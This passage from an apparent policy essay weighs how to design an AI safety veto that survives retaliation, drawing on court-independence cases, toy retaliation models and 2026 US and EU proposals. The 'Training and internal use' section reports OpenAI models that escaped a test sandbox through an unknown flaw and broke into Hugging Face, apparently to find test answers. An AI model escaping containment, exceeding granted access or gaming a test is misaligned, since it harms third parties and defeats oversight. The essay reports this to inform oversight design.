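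Kenya again fits the theory, since each leading politician could expect to need the Court. Japan also fits, since one party governed almost without a break for decades and judges who ruled against it had worse careers. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, by Boston, Carlson and colleagues, argues that competition inside a legislature can also make courts more independent. That may explain the failure of Roosevelt's 1937 court-packing plan better than the original theory does, because his party had little reason to fear losing the next election but was badly divided.

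Poland is harder for the theory to explain. Law and Justice had just spent eight years in opposition when it attacked the tribunal, so it knew that it could lose. But the calculation above assumes that the next government gains control of a captured court, and Law and Justice's judges stayed. After the party lost power in 2023, the tribunal ruled against the new government. Packing a court with judges who serve long terms can give a party the same insurance as leaving the court independent, and more control while it governs.

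The theory also explains little about companies. A governing party may need the court if it loses the next election, but an AI developer can rarely expect to need a body that blocks its models, unless that body also holds back its competitors.

The political scientist Georg Vanberg, who studied Germany's constitutional court, argues that governments obey a court if voters value it and can see when the government disobeys, because defiance then loses votes. Both conditions are necessary. Roosevelt's court-packing plan was highly visible, and public support for it fell. Few voters followed the WTO's appointments or had heard of the health-research agency, so attacking either body carried little political risk.

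This theory fits the OpenAI case quite well if the employees count as the public. They could see exactly what the board had done, but the board had given them no reason to support it. The theory also helps explain the Elevidys reversal, in which the visible and sympathetic people were the families who wanted the drug.

Poland again fits the pattern poorly, because large crowds marched for the tribunal but Law and Justice still won the next election, in 2019. Voters may care about a court but care more about other issues. The International Criminal Court faces a different problem, because many of its supporters live in Europe and can't vote against an American president.

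No explanation covers every case. Public support explains the widest range of cases, including the company and the health agencies, but it is the easiest explanation to fit to a case once the outcome is known, because one can nearly always find some group whose support was present or missing.

### Do written rules only reflect power?

A skeptic could say that design explains nothing, because strong groups write rules that suit them and the rules last as long as those groups stay strong. On this view, the Federal Reserve kept its protection because investors and judges feared the consequences of removing it, and the commission lost a stricter clause because no group that powerful needed it. Binder's results and the weak correlations for judges are consistent with this argument.

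Lewis tried to address this objection by controlling for the type of work an agency did and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. Agencies with the protective features still tended to last longer. That helps, but these controls are crude measures of an agency's political support. Lewis's own explanation is also partly political. It holds that agencies protected from the president stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. Lewis assumed this closeness because there was no way to measure it across agencies.

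The best evidence comes from cases where opponents had a majority and still failed. In 1805 a majority of senators voted to convict Justice Chase on three charges, and only the two-thirds rule kept him in office. In 2017 Kenyatta's party had a majority in parliament, but not the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. Both rules were written by other people under a different balance of power, and still held after it changed.

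Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats, so the same kind of rule didn't protect Hungary's court. A voting threshold therefore matters most when opponents can win an ordinary vote but can't rewrite the rules. Opponents in a democracy are often in that position, so design still matters, though the skeptic is right that it can't stop an opponent who controls everything.

Rules can also give supporters time to organize. Roosevelt's court-packing plan spent five and a half months in Congress, long enough for opposition to grow. Hungary's parliament took three weeks to strip its court of power over taxes, and OpenAI's board had five days. More time would probably not have saved the Hungarian court, since Fidesz had the votes throughout, but it might have helped OpenAI's directors, who had not made their case to the employees.

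### What fourteen cases can't settle

Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations, but the table has only fourteen cases. Several of these cases share a country, an agency or a president, so they are not fully independent. The table also largely omits bodies that kept quiet and bodies so secure that nobody tried to attack them.

Even a well-documented outcome can have several explanations. In *Judicial Independence* (2002), the political scientist Charles Cameron considers a dispute in which a court and one politician want the same result and get it. The politician may have influenced the judges, the judges may have influenced the politician, or either may have produced the result alone. OpenAI's two delayed releases raise the same problem, because the managers may have wanted to wait anyway.

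The statistics also predate most of the recent attacks. Lewis's data end in 1997, Clark's in 2006 and Binder's in 2019. In July 2026, Versteeg described courts in established democracies that challenged the measures against them and others that lost their independence, but it is too early to know how many of the changes will last.

Finally, eight of the fourteen cases involve courts or tribunals, which often rule after the damage has begun. Kenya could rerun its election and Hungary could refund a tax, but nobody can recall a dangerous AI model once people have copied it. The closest match to an AI safety veto in the table is Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the market, a single success under a law that Congress replaced the same year.

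## Design choices for a veto over AI training and release

A law on AI can set a better default than the 60-day clock that Frances Kelsey had to keep restarting. If a developer needs the checking body's approval before it releases a frontier model, the model stays unreleased when the body fails to act because it is unstaffed, frightened or underfunded.

The alternative to requiring approval is to let developers release any model unless the body objects. This is cheaper and delays fewer harmless models. It suits the small updates that developers release constantly, since no agency could review each one. For a new frontier model, requiring approval seems worthwhile, though its main drawbacks are delay and the temptation for cautious officials to keep asking for more data.

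### Training and internal use

A veto on release comes too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face break-in began as an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack with their safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that fetched software for them. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that they got into several outside systems. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

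The veto should cover internal use as well as release, at least for models that are very good at hacking or at doing AI research without supervision. But if developers needed approval for every experiment, ordinary research would stop, and so would many useful safety tests. The body holding the veto could instead approve a plan for containing and monitoring experiments, and let the developer work freely within it.

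A training run is harder to judge, because nobody knows beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. The law could set checkpoints, for instance each time the developer has used a fixed amount of computing power. At each checkpoint, the developer would test the unfinished model and send the body the results. Training could then continue unless the body objected within a few days, because idle chips are expensive and most results will be unremarkable. If a result exceeds a published danger level, training should stop until the body agrees to let it continue. Developers could run weak tests to keep the results low, so the body must be able to repeat the tests itself.

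### What justifies a block

The body also needs grounds for saying no, and some are much easier to prove than others.

| Ground for a block | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The developer withholds logs or refuses access to the model | A model with complete records can still be dangerous |
| Test result | The model breaks into a standard set of test networks | Developers can train for the test, and tests go out of date |
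| Comparison | The model helps attackers clearly more than models already on sale | Many small increases can add up |
| Judgment | Members consider the risk unacceptable | Hard to prove and easy to abuse |

Missing evidence should block a release automatically. Kenya's Supreme Court could defend annulling the 2017 presidential election partly because the electoral commission had refused to open its servers. The veto body's judgment alone should justify only a short block while it looks for stronger evidence.

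Comparing a new model with those already on sale would have helped in June 2026, when weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. But if the body holding the veto always compares new models with the latest ones, each can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. To limit this, the body could keep the same baseline for a year at a time.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favors private verification of AI, said in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes too quickly for legislation. The law should therefore leave test scores to the veto body, which should set them by published rule. A change should not apply to a model already under review, because members could otherwise tighten a test to catch one company.

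The body could also hold developers to their own safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such rules. They are easier to agree on, but they let the developer control what triggers the veto. According to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

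### Holds that expire

As the earlier model showed, a short hold gives the developer less to gain from retaliation than an open-ended ban, unless the developer expects renewals. Suppose each 30-day hold costs the developer h and has a probability r of being renewed. The expected total loss is h/(1 − r). If h is $0.5 billion, the loss is $1 billion when r is 50 percent and $5 billion when r is 90 percent. A body that renews holds by habit therefore gives developers a far stronger incentive to attack it, so it should have to give new reasons for each renewal.

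The law must also specify whether a hold lapses or continues if the members miss the renewal date. If it lapses, the developer gains by preventing the members from renewing it. If it continues, the model can stay blocked indefinitely without anyone having to justify the decision.

A court can resolve the case if the body holding the veto takes too long to decide. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes a similar rule in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would let employees go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided their case within 180 days. An AI developer would need an answer much sooner, perhaps within ten days, and the model should stay blocked until the developer gets one.

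In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. This is a good reason to limit renewals. For example, after three renewals, the law could require the body to convince a court that the danger persists.

Short holds work best when the developer can fix the problem quickly, as Anthropic did in June. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, each renewal gives the developer another chance to defeat the hold. The body therefore also needs the power to impose a long ban, which should require more votes than a short hold, such as four of five members instead of three.

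### Members, and the danger of capture

Dividing the appointments, for example among the president, the two chambers of the legislature, the courts and a scientific academy, is safer than letting one official appoint all five members. Voters would know whom to blame if one official made every appointment, but that official, or a developer with influence over them, would control the veto. In Kenya, a commission on which judges and lawyers outnumbered the president's choices helped to protect the Supreme Court. Divided appointments take longer, however, and the members may agree on little.

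If members serve ten-year terms and one term ends every two years, even a president who makes every appointment could normally fill only two seats in four years. Members should stay until their successors take office, a rule that would have kept the World Trade Organization's appeals court working for longer. But an appointing official who likes a member might then never name a successor, so someone else should fill the seat after, say, 60 days.

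Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US president could probably dismiss the members anyway. These rules would better protect a state-level, foreign or international body.

A strong veto also gives developers more reason to try to capture the body that holds it. A developer with allies on the body could get its own models approved and its competitors' models blocked. Requiring four of five votes for approval would make it harder to get a dangerous release approved, but it would also let two captured members block a rival's model. Requiring three of five votes, with empty seats counted as votes against, seems a reasonable compromise.

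Members should also own no shares in AI companies and take no jobs at them for some years after leaving, although these rules will deter some of the people who understand the technology best. An outside court needs the power to suspend a member whose appointment was unlawful.

### Money

A yearly budget lets the legislature correct a wasteful agency but also punish an honest one, as Congress did to the health-research agency after its advice on back pain. Funding the agency through fees from developers avoids the risk of such punishment. But a fee for each approval gives the agency a reason to approve, and developers can stop paying voluntary fees.

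A levy on AI developers, fixed by law for several years, would be a safer way to fund the body that holds the veto. If the body costs $100 million a year and five developers share the bill equally, each pays $20 million, or 0.2 percent of the value of a $10 billion release. The legislature would lose some control over spending, so it should still audit the accounts. A company's internal committee needs a similar guarantee of funding, because managers could otherwise cut its staff after an unwelcome decision.

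### Staff who can see for themselves

An approval rule needs people to do the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a rule would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing center. An understaffed agency develops a backlog and then faces pressure to approve models it has barely examined.

The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Freedman prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results. Competition might attract skills and offer salaries that a government can't match.

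If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Hashim (2026) reports, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, that the legal researcher Charlie Bullock made this objection to a draft bill Anthropic had circulated. Stan reports that the companies are to hire the auditors themselves under the White House accord. The checking body could avoid most of this problem and still use private expertise if it assigned the auditors and paid them from the levy.

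The staff also need direct access to models and logs. If the Hugging Face break-in is typical, a body that waits for the developer's report may learn of an incident only after the victim does. California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

Access also increases the risk of theft, since each outsider who can copy a model's weights is another person a thief could target. Staff could work on the company's computers without taking copies. They would still need a digital fingerprint of the weights to check that the model on sale was the one they had tested.

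### Reasons the public can read

The Commerce Department never publicly explained its June block in detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). So the department did not have to convince anyone outside it that the evidence was sound. The Cato Institute called the shortage of known facts a troubling sign for the rule of law.

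Publishing its reasons also helps the body that holds the veto. OpenAI's employees might have been slower to side with Altman if the board had told them more about why it fired him. But publishing every detail could help attackers exploit a flaw or developers cheat on a test.

The body could publish a summary within two days and give the full file to the developer and to a judge with a technical adviser. The summary should include the kind of danger, the rule the model failed, and what would end the hold. The body should also explain its approvals, since a frightened body is most likely to get those wrong.

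### Overruling one decision

A veto that nobody can overrule is itself dangerous, because the members of the body that holds it may be wrong or may use safety as an excuse to hurt a company they dislike. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Appeals to a court help when the body has broken the law, but judges are poorly placed to decide how much risk a country should accept.

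An override lets elected officials set aside a veto without taking control of the body that issued it. For example, the president or legislature could release one named model after two weeks' public notice, and the officials responsible would sign a statement accepting the risk that the body had described. The body's members would keep their jobs and powers. There was no such override for US Supreme Court rulings in 1937, and President Roosevelt tried to change the Court itself by adding justices.

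*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a much more extreme case, an AI system with authority over people. It argues that using an override must not require abilities that the overriding institution lacks. The same applies here, because politicians can't take responsibility for a risk they don't understand. The body therefore has to describe the risk in plain language.

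If officials can override the veto, a well-connected developer may get an override for a dangerous model. The veto becomes symbolic if officials sign an override every time a big company asks. Requiring a delay and signatures makes this less likely, because someone will have to answer for an accident. An emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks that the model could help stop, may justify a faster override for a few named users. Publishing a model's weights should require a longer notice period, since nobody can undo it.

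### Who carries out the block

If no one but the developer can switch the model off, the developer can defy an AI veto as easily as governments defied the rulings of the Polish and Southern African tribunals.

A court can impose fines, but they must exceed what the developer would lose by complying. If a 30-day hold costs the developer $500 million, paying a fine below about $17 million a day is cheaper than stopping sales. For secret internal use, where the body might discover only half the violations, the fine would have to be twice as high.

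Another design choice is whether the government must go to court before it blocks a model. Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department ask a judge first, according to Hashim. That guards against another order like the one in June, but the model may stay on sale while the judge decides. If the block takes effect first and the judge reviews it within days, the public is safer and the developer still gets a hearing.

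Computing providers can act faster than courts. LBC reports that on the night of the June order, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to cut off both models for "all users in all regions". A law could let the checking body itself give computing providers such an instruction.

But providers have their own interests. Amazon had also reported the flaw that led to the order. A provider loses money when a large customer stops, but may gain if that customer is a competitor. Google runs many of its models in its own data centers, so in those cases the provider and the target are the same company.

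### One veto or several

Several bodies with separate powers are harder to defeat than one. Asterisk compares this to an aircraft that can still land after losing an engine, and proposes technical staff for Congress and a network of experts to help state attorneys general. By contrast, a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to let states keep stronger rules.

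More vetoes also mean more mistakes. Suppose each body catches 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones.

| Independent bodies | Dangerous models caught | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 27% |

The gain disappears if the bodies are not independent. Rost argues that separate checks on a far more capable system can fail together because they all depend on the same ability to understand it. If a regulator, an auditor and a company committee all read the same test report, a model that cheats on the test gets past all three. A second body is worth having mainly if it runs different tests and answers to different people.

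A sensible arrangement would let any one of two or three bodies pause training or release for about ten days, but allow only one of them to impose a longer block. Asterisk acknowledges that dividing authority can slow good policy as well as bad.

### A five-member body and a $10 billion release

The earlier model of retaliation can show how these choices work together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects $10 billion from a new AI model and a five-member body wants to stop it.

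In the weak design, the president appoints and can dismiss the body's members. The model goes on sale unless they act, their bans are open-ended, they give no reasons, and only the developer can carry out the order. The developer can win by getting friendly members appointed (a 40 percent chance), by leaving the body without a quorum or a budget (20 percent), or by ignoring the order without consequences (20 percent).

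If these chances are independent, all three attempts fail with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 38 percent. The developer therefore has a 62 percent chance of success and an expected gain of $6.2 billion against a cost of $2 billion.

The better design makes five changes:

- **Approval before release** cuts the chance of winning by disabling the body to 5 percent, because a disabled body can't approve anything.
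- **Divided appointments and staggered terms** cut the chance of getting friendly members to 5 percent.
- **Outside enforcement** cuts the chance of getting away with defiance to 5 percent.
- **Published reasons** raise the cost of retaliation to $4 billion, because the developer must attack a case that customers and voters have read.
- **Thirty-day holds**, which the developer expects the body to renew half the time, reduce what is at stake to $1 billion.

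The table compares the developer's expected gain with its cost, in billions of dollars.

| Change | If it is the only change | With all the changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| None (weak design) | 6.2 against 2: retaliation pays | Same |
| Approval before release | 5.4 against 2: pays | 5.4 against 2: pays |
| Divided appointments, staggered terms | 3.9 against 2: pays | 2.8 against 2: pays |
| Outside enforcement | 5.4 against 2: pays | 1.4 against 2: does not pay |
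| Published reasons | 6.2 against 4: pays | 1.4 against 4: does not pay |
| 30-day holds | 0.6 against 2: does not pay | 0.1 against 4: does not pay |

Protecting the members is not enough, because the developer can still starve the body of funds or defy it. The table has no row for secure funding because it protects against the same tactic as the approval rule. Secure funding matters more for an order to withdraw a model already on sale, because disabling the body then helps the developer.

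Short holds look like the best single change, but they can fail to deter an attack on a weak body. If the developer expects a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, the stake rises to $5 billion and the attack becomes profitable again. The developer may also want to be rid of the body before its next model. If that is worth another $10 billion, the expected gain from attacking a weak body with short holds is $6.8 billion. The full design still deters the attack, since 14 percent of $11 billion is only $1.6 billion.

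The weakest assumption is that the appointments, the budget and the penalties are independent of one another, because a president and legislature who side with the developer can change all three together. With $11 billion at stake, retaliation that costs $4 billion pays once its chance of success passes 36 percent, and such allies could easily raise it that high.

### The cost of a mistaken block

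The members will sometimes block a safe model. Suppose they review nineteen safe models and one that would cause $50 billion of harm. Their tests catch a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 percent of the time. On average they would block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of their blocks would be mistakes even though the tests are fairly good.

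If users lose as much from a block as the developer does, a 30-day hold costs $1 billion and a permanent ban costs $20 billion. The blocks prevent $45 billion of harm on average. They cost $2.8 billion in total if they are all 30-day holds, but $56 billion if they are all permanent bans, which would therefore do more harm than good.

This assumes that a month is long enough to clear a safe model or fix a dangerous one, which won't always be true. The June block took 18 days to resolve, but it concerned one narrow flaw. If a model could do far more than $50 billion of damage, a long ban might be worthwhile, preferably after the body has used a first hold to rule out a false alarm.

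The government could repay part of a developer's losses after a mistaken hold, which would weaken the developer's motive to retaliate. The money should not come from the veto body's own budget, because that would give its members another reason not to veto.

### A quiet body and its first cases

A long record without a single block is a reason for suspicion, although the body may have had nothing to stop. As a rough check, the same figures imply that a body with these tests would flag 14 percent of models, so its chance of completing twenty reviews without a block would be about 5 percent. Even if every model were safe, the chance would be only 12 percent, because imperfect tests produce false alarms.

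A veto body that rarely refuses an application may still be working, because developers may fix problems before the review to avoid a refusal. The body should record what developers changed before they applied and what it asked them to change afterward. An outside inspector could also submit a model with a deliberate flaw to test whether the reviewers catch it.

A new body must also decide whether to use its power early on small matters. Each use may make obedience more normal and give the staff practice. After the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a request, also reported by DW, to limit its next model to vetted partners. But the order also brought a lawsuit and questions from both parties in Congress, so it may have increased the government's authority over developers but reduced its support elsewhere.

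The best early cases probably involve missing logs or refused access, because the body can prove them easily and the developer can end the hold within days. If the body starts with a disputable judgment about a popular model, it risks losing before anyone has a reason to defend it. But it should not wait for a perfect case, because the first seriously dangerous model may come early.

### Rivals abroad

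Developers will object that a veto only helps competitors in countries without one. The toy model by Sahoo and colleagues supports part of this objection. Each actor in it chooses a level of restraint between 0 and 1. With the default values, voluntary restraint settles at only 0.15, and an actor gains more from being careless when the others are careful. The model is about military uses of AI, but the same incentive applies to commercial races. A national veto can solve this problem among domestic developers by binding all of them, but it doesn't bind their foreign competitors.

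The objection is fairly weak for short holds on release. If a country's developers are six months ahead, a 30-day hold uses up at most a sixth of the lead, and probably less, because research can usually continue during the hold. The law can apply the same tests to foreign models sold in the country, so foreign developers don't win customers there by skipping them. Releasing a model first is also no advantage if it would help criminals attack the country's own hospitals.

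The objection is much stronger against a long halt to training. Capable models help to build their successors, so a halt may set a developer back by more than the months it lasts. If a less careful developer abroad takes the lead, the halt could increase the danger. A long halt makes sense if the model would be so dangerous to its own makers that nobody should want to build it first, or if the main rivals also agree to stop and each can check that the others have.

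## The proposals of 2026 judged by the record

Congress has not passed a law that creates a safety veto for AI. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The main proposals by early December were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer must do before releasing a model and in who tests it.

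### FRONTIER: private verifiers and a power to suspend

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July. It covered any developer that had begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and added tiers for the biggest spenders, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Licensed private verifiers would check the developers' work. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, notes that the department could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

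Under this version, a model could go on sale unless officials acted. According to the summary, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, a 30-day hold cost the developer $500 million. If defying the hold counted as one violation a day, the fines would total at most $30 million, so the developer would save money by ignoring the hold.

Supporters liked the bill's flexibility. The Alliance for a Better Future called it "a serious step forward" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Critics doubted that anyone could enforce it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" and points out that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.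 ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no way to report violations and that the bill would override state safeguards.

Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision also sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials who want to block a model could not show that it violates one. They would have to rely on their own judgment of the danger, the weakest of the grounds described earlier.

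### MONITOR: no release without approval

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It is the only one of the three bills with a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organizations to do the testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake.

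Congress adopted this default rule for drugs in 1962, after thalidomide. It also lets officials quietly hurt a company they dislike by leaving its application unanswered, much as Poland's government left court rulings unpublished. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, under which Anthropic lost two models for 18 days without a written account of the evidence. A licensing law would improve on that only if it made the conditions for approval public and let a developer take an unanswered application to a judge within days.

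### SAFE: government testers inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. A rule covering internal use would have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

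Unlike the other bills, the draft also covers model development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the computing power and other inputs that go into them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would probably fight this harder than a delay to one product, because it would affect every later model too.

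Maloy supports the bill because it "brings in an outside set of eyes" and leaves room for Utah's own rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

The main criticism is the timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. Until then the secretary could stop a model but would lack the standards and embedded testers that are supposed to inform the decision, which is close to the situation in June 2026.

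### Anthropic's draft: proving the danger to a judge

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, to impose a block. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

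Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim explains. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

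Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Anthropic's draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

The draft does not let officials block a model because evidence is missing, so they could not use the method Kelsey used against thalidomide. A judge might also read "imminent" as requiring that a disaster be probable. If a model had a 10 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, ten times the threshold, but that judge would let the release go ahead.

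The June block would probably have failed this test, since several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic might see preventing such blocks as the purpose of the test. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks the company worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. The June block makes that fear reasonable. A judge with life tenure is also better protected than any official in the three congressional bills.

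But the judge can act only if the Commerce Department brings a case, so although the draft would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavored developer, it would do nothing to stop a president from protecting a friendly one.

Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had promoted since June. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of the draft, credits it with good rules on company security and with provisions on automated AI research that the July FRONTIER Act lacked. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

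### California's law: disclosure without a veto

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use the law to stop a release.

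California's legislature had first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop them. Many AI companies and investors campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a working group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, built SB 53 on the group's "trust, but verify" approach, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

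Opponents of a veto defeated it before anyone could use it, and they had less reason to attack the law that survived. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Disclosure could still support a veto held by someone else. A regulator that wants to block a model needs evidence, and it can look for some by comparing what the developer does with the promises in its published framework. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can weaken them. SB 53 may so far have avoided the kind of retaliation that followed the back-pain guideline because few customers have changed what they buy after reading a safety report.

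### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has more formal power than any of these American laws grants. Its AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

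A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. For a developer with revenue of $60 billion (an invented figure), the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion. That would exceed a $500 million gain from defying a 30-day hold, but not a $10 billion gain from defying a permanent ban.

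Developers don't need approval before release, so they can still release a model if the office does nothing. The Act also exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market, which leaves much internal testing outside the office's control.

An American president can't dismiss the Commission's officials, but can retaliate against them from outside. In December 2025 the US barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country because of his role in Europe's rules for online platforms. He had already left office, so the ban could not affect his decisions as commissioner, but officials now deciding whether to withdraw an American model will know about it. The Commission must also consider tariffs and trade talks, which gives it more reasons for anticipatory restraint than a single-purpose agency has.

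### Who could dismiss the people in charge

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, putting a new office inside the Commerce Department sacrifices little independence that Congress could otherwise have given an executive agency. It also adds none, because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will and the head of the new office would answer to both.

Two other bills share the weakness of relying on officials chosen by the president. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a Cabinet department to police the industry. A ban written into law helps because officials don't have to decide each time whether to say no, but the president's appointees would still decide whether to enforce it. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would give the Homeland Security secretary,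 also a Cabinet member, a leading role in shutting down AI models that have gone out of control.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a commission whose members the president would promise not to dismiss. There is a precedent for such a promise, weak as it sounds. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, dismissed, although a Justice Department regulation protected him. The public reaction was so strong that Nixon gave the next prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, more protection, promising not to remove him unless eight leading members of Congress broadly agreed. Jaworski kept his job, and in 1974 the Supreme Court held that the regulation bound the executive branch until the executive revoked it.

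The first promise failed, and the second held largely because Nixon could no longer risk breaking it. A promise about an AI commission would work the same way, by making a dismissal politically riskier. It would be stronger if the president put it in a regulation and named the members of Congress who had to agree to a dismissal. A successor could still revoke it, and a president who opposed the commission would have no reason to make the promise.

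Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would instead have an independent body set standards and audit companies. The US already has a similar body for accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded by fees from those companies and from brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. The board's record is not very encouraging. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from dismissal. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board, but the plan failed on a Senate procedural rule. The commission's new chairman pushed out the board's head that same year.

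A president would find it harder to influence a fully private body, because the government would not appoint its members. But that body could stop a release only if a law, an insurer or a large customer required its approval. Independent standards could still push officials to use a political veto more honestly. If a model failed an outside body's published test, a Commerce Secretary who approved the model anyway would have to explain why.

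### How the proposals compare

The table scores each measure on features that helped the bodies described earlier.

| Measure | Model waits if officials do nothing | Covers internal use | Tests independent of the developer | Decision protected from the US president | States can go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Partly: the July text reached development | Partly: licensed private verifiers | No | Yes, in the revision |
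| MONITOR Act | Yes | Approval applies to release | Partly: private verifiers | No | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Partly: tests come first | Yes | Yes: government testers | No | Yes |
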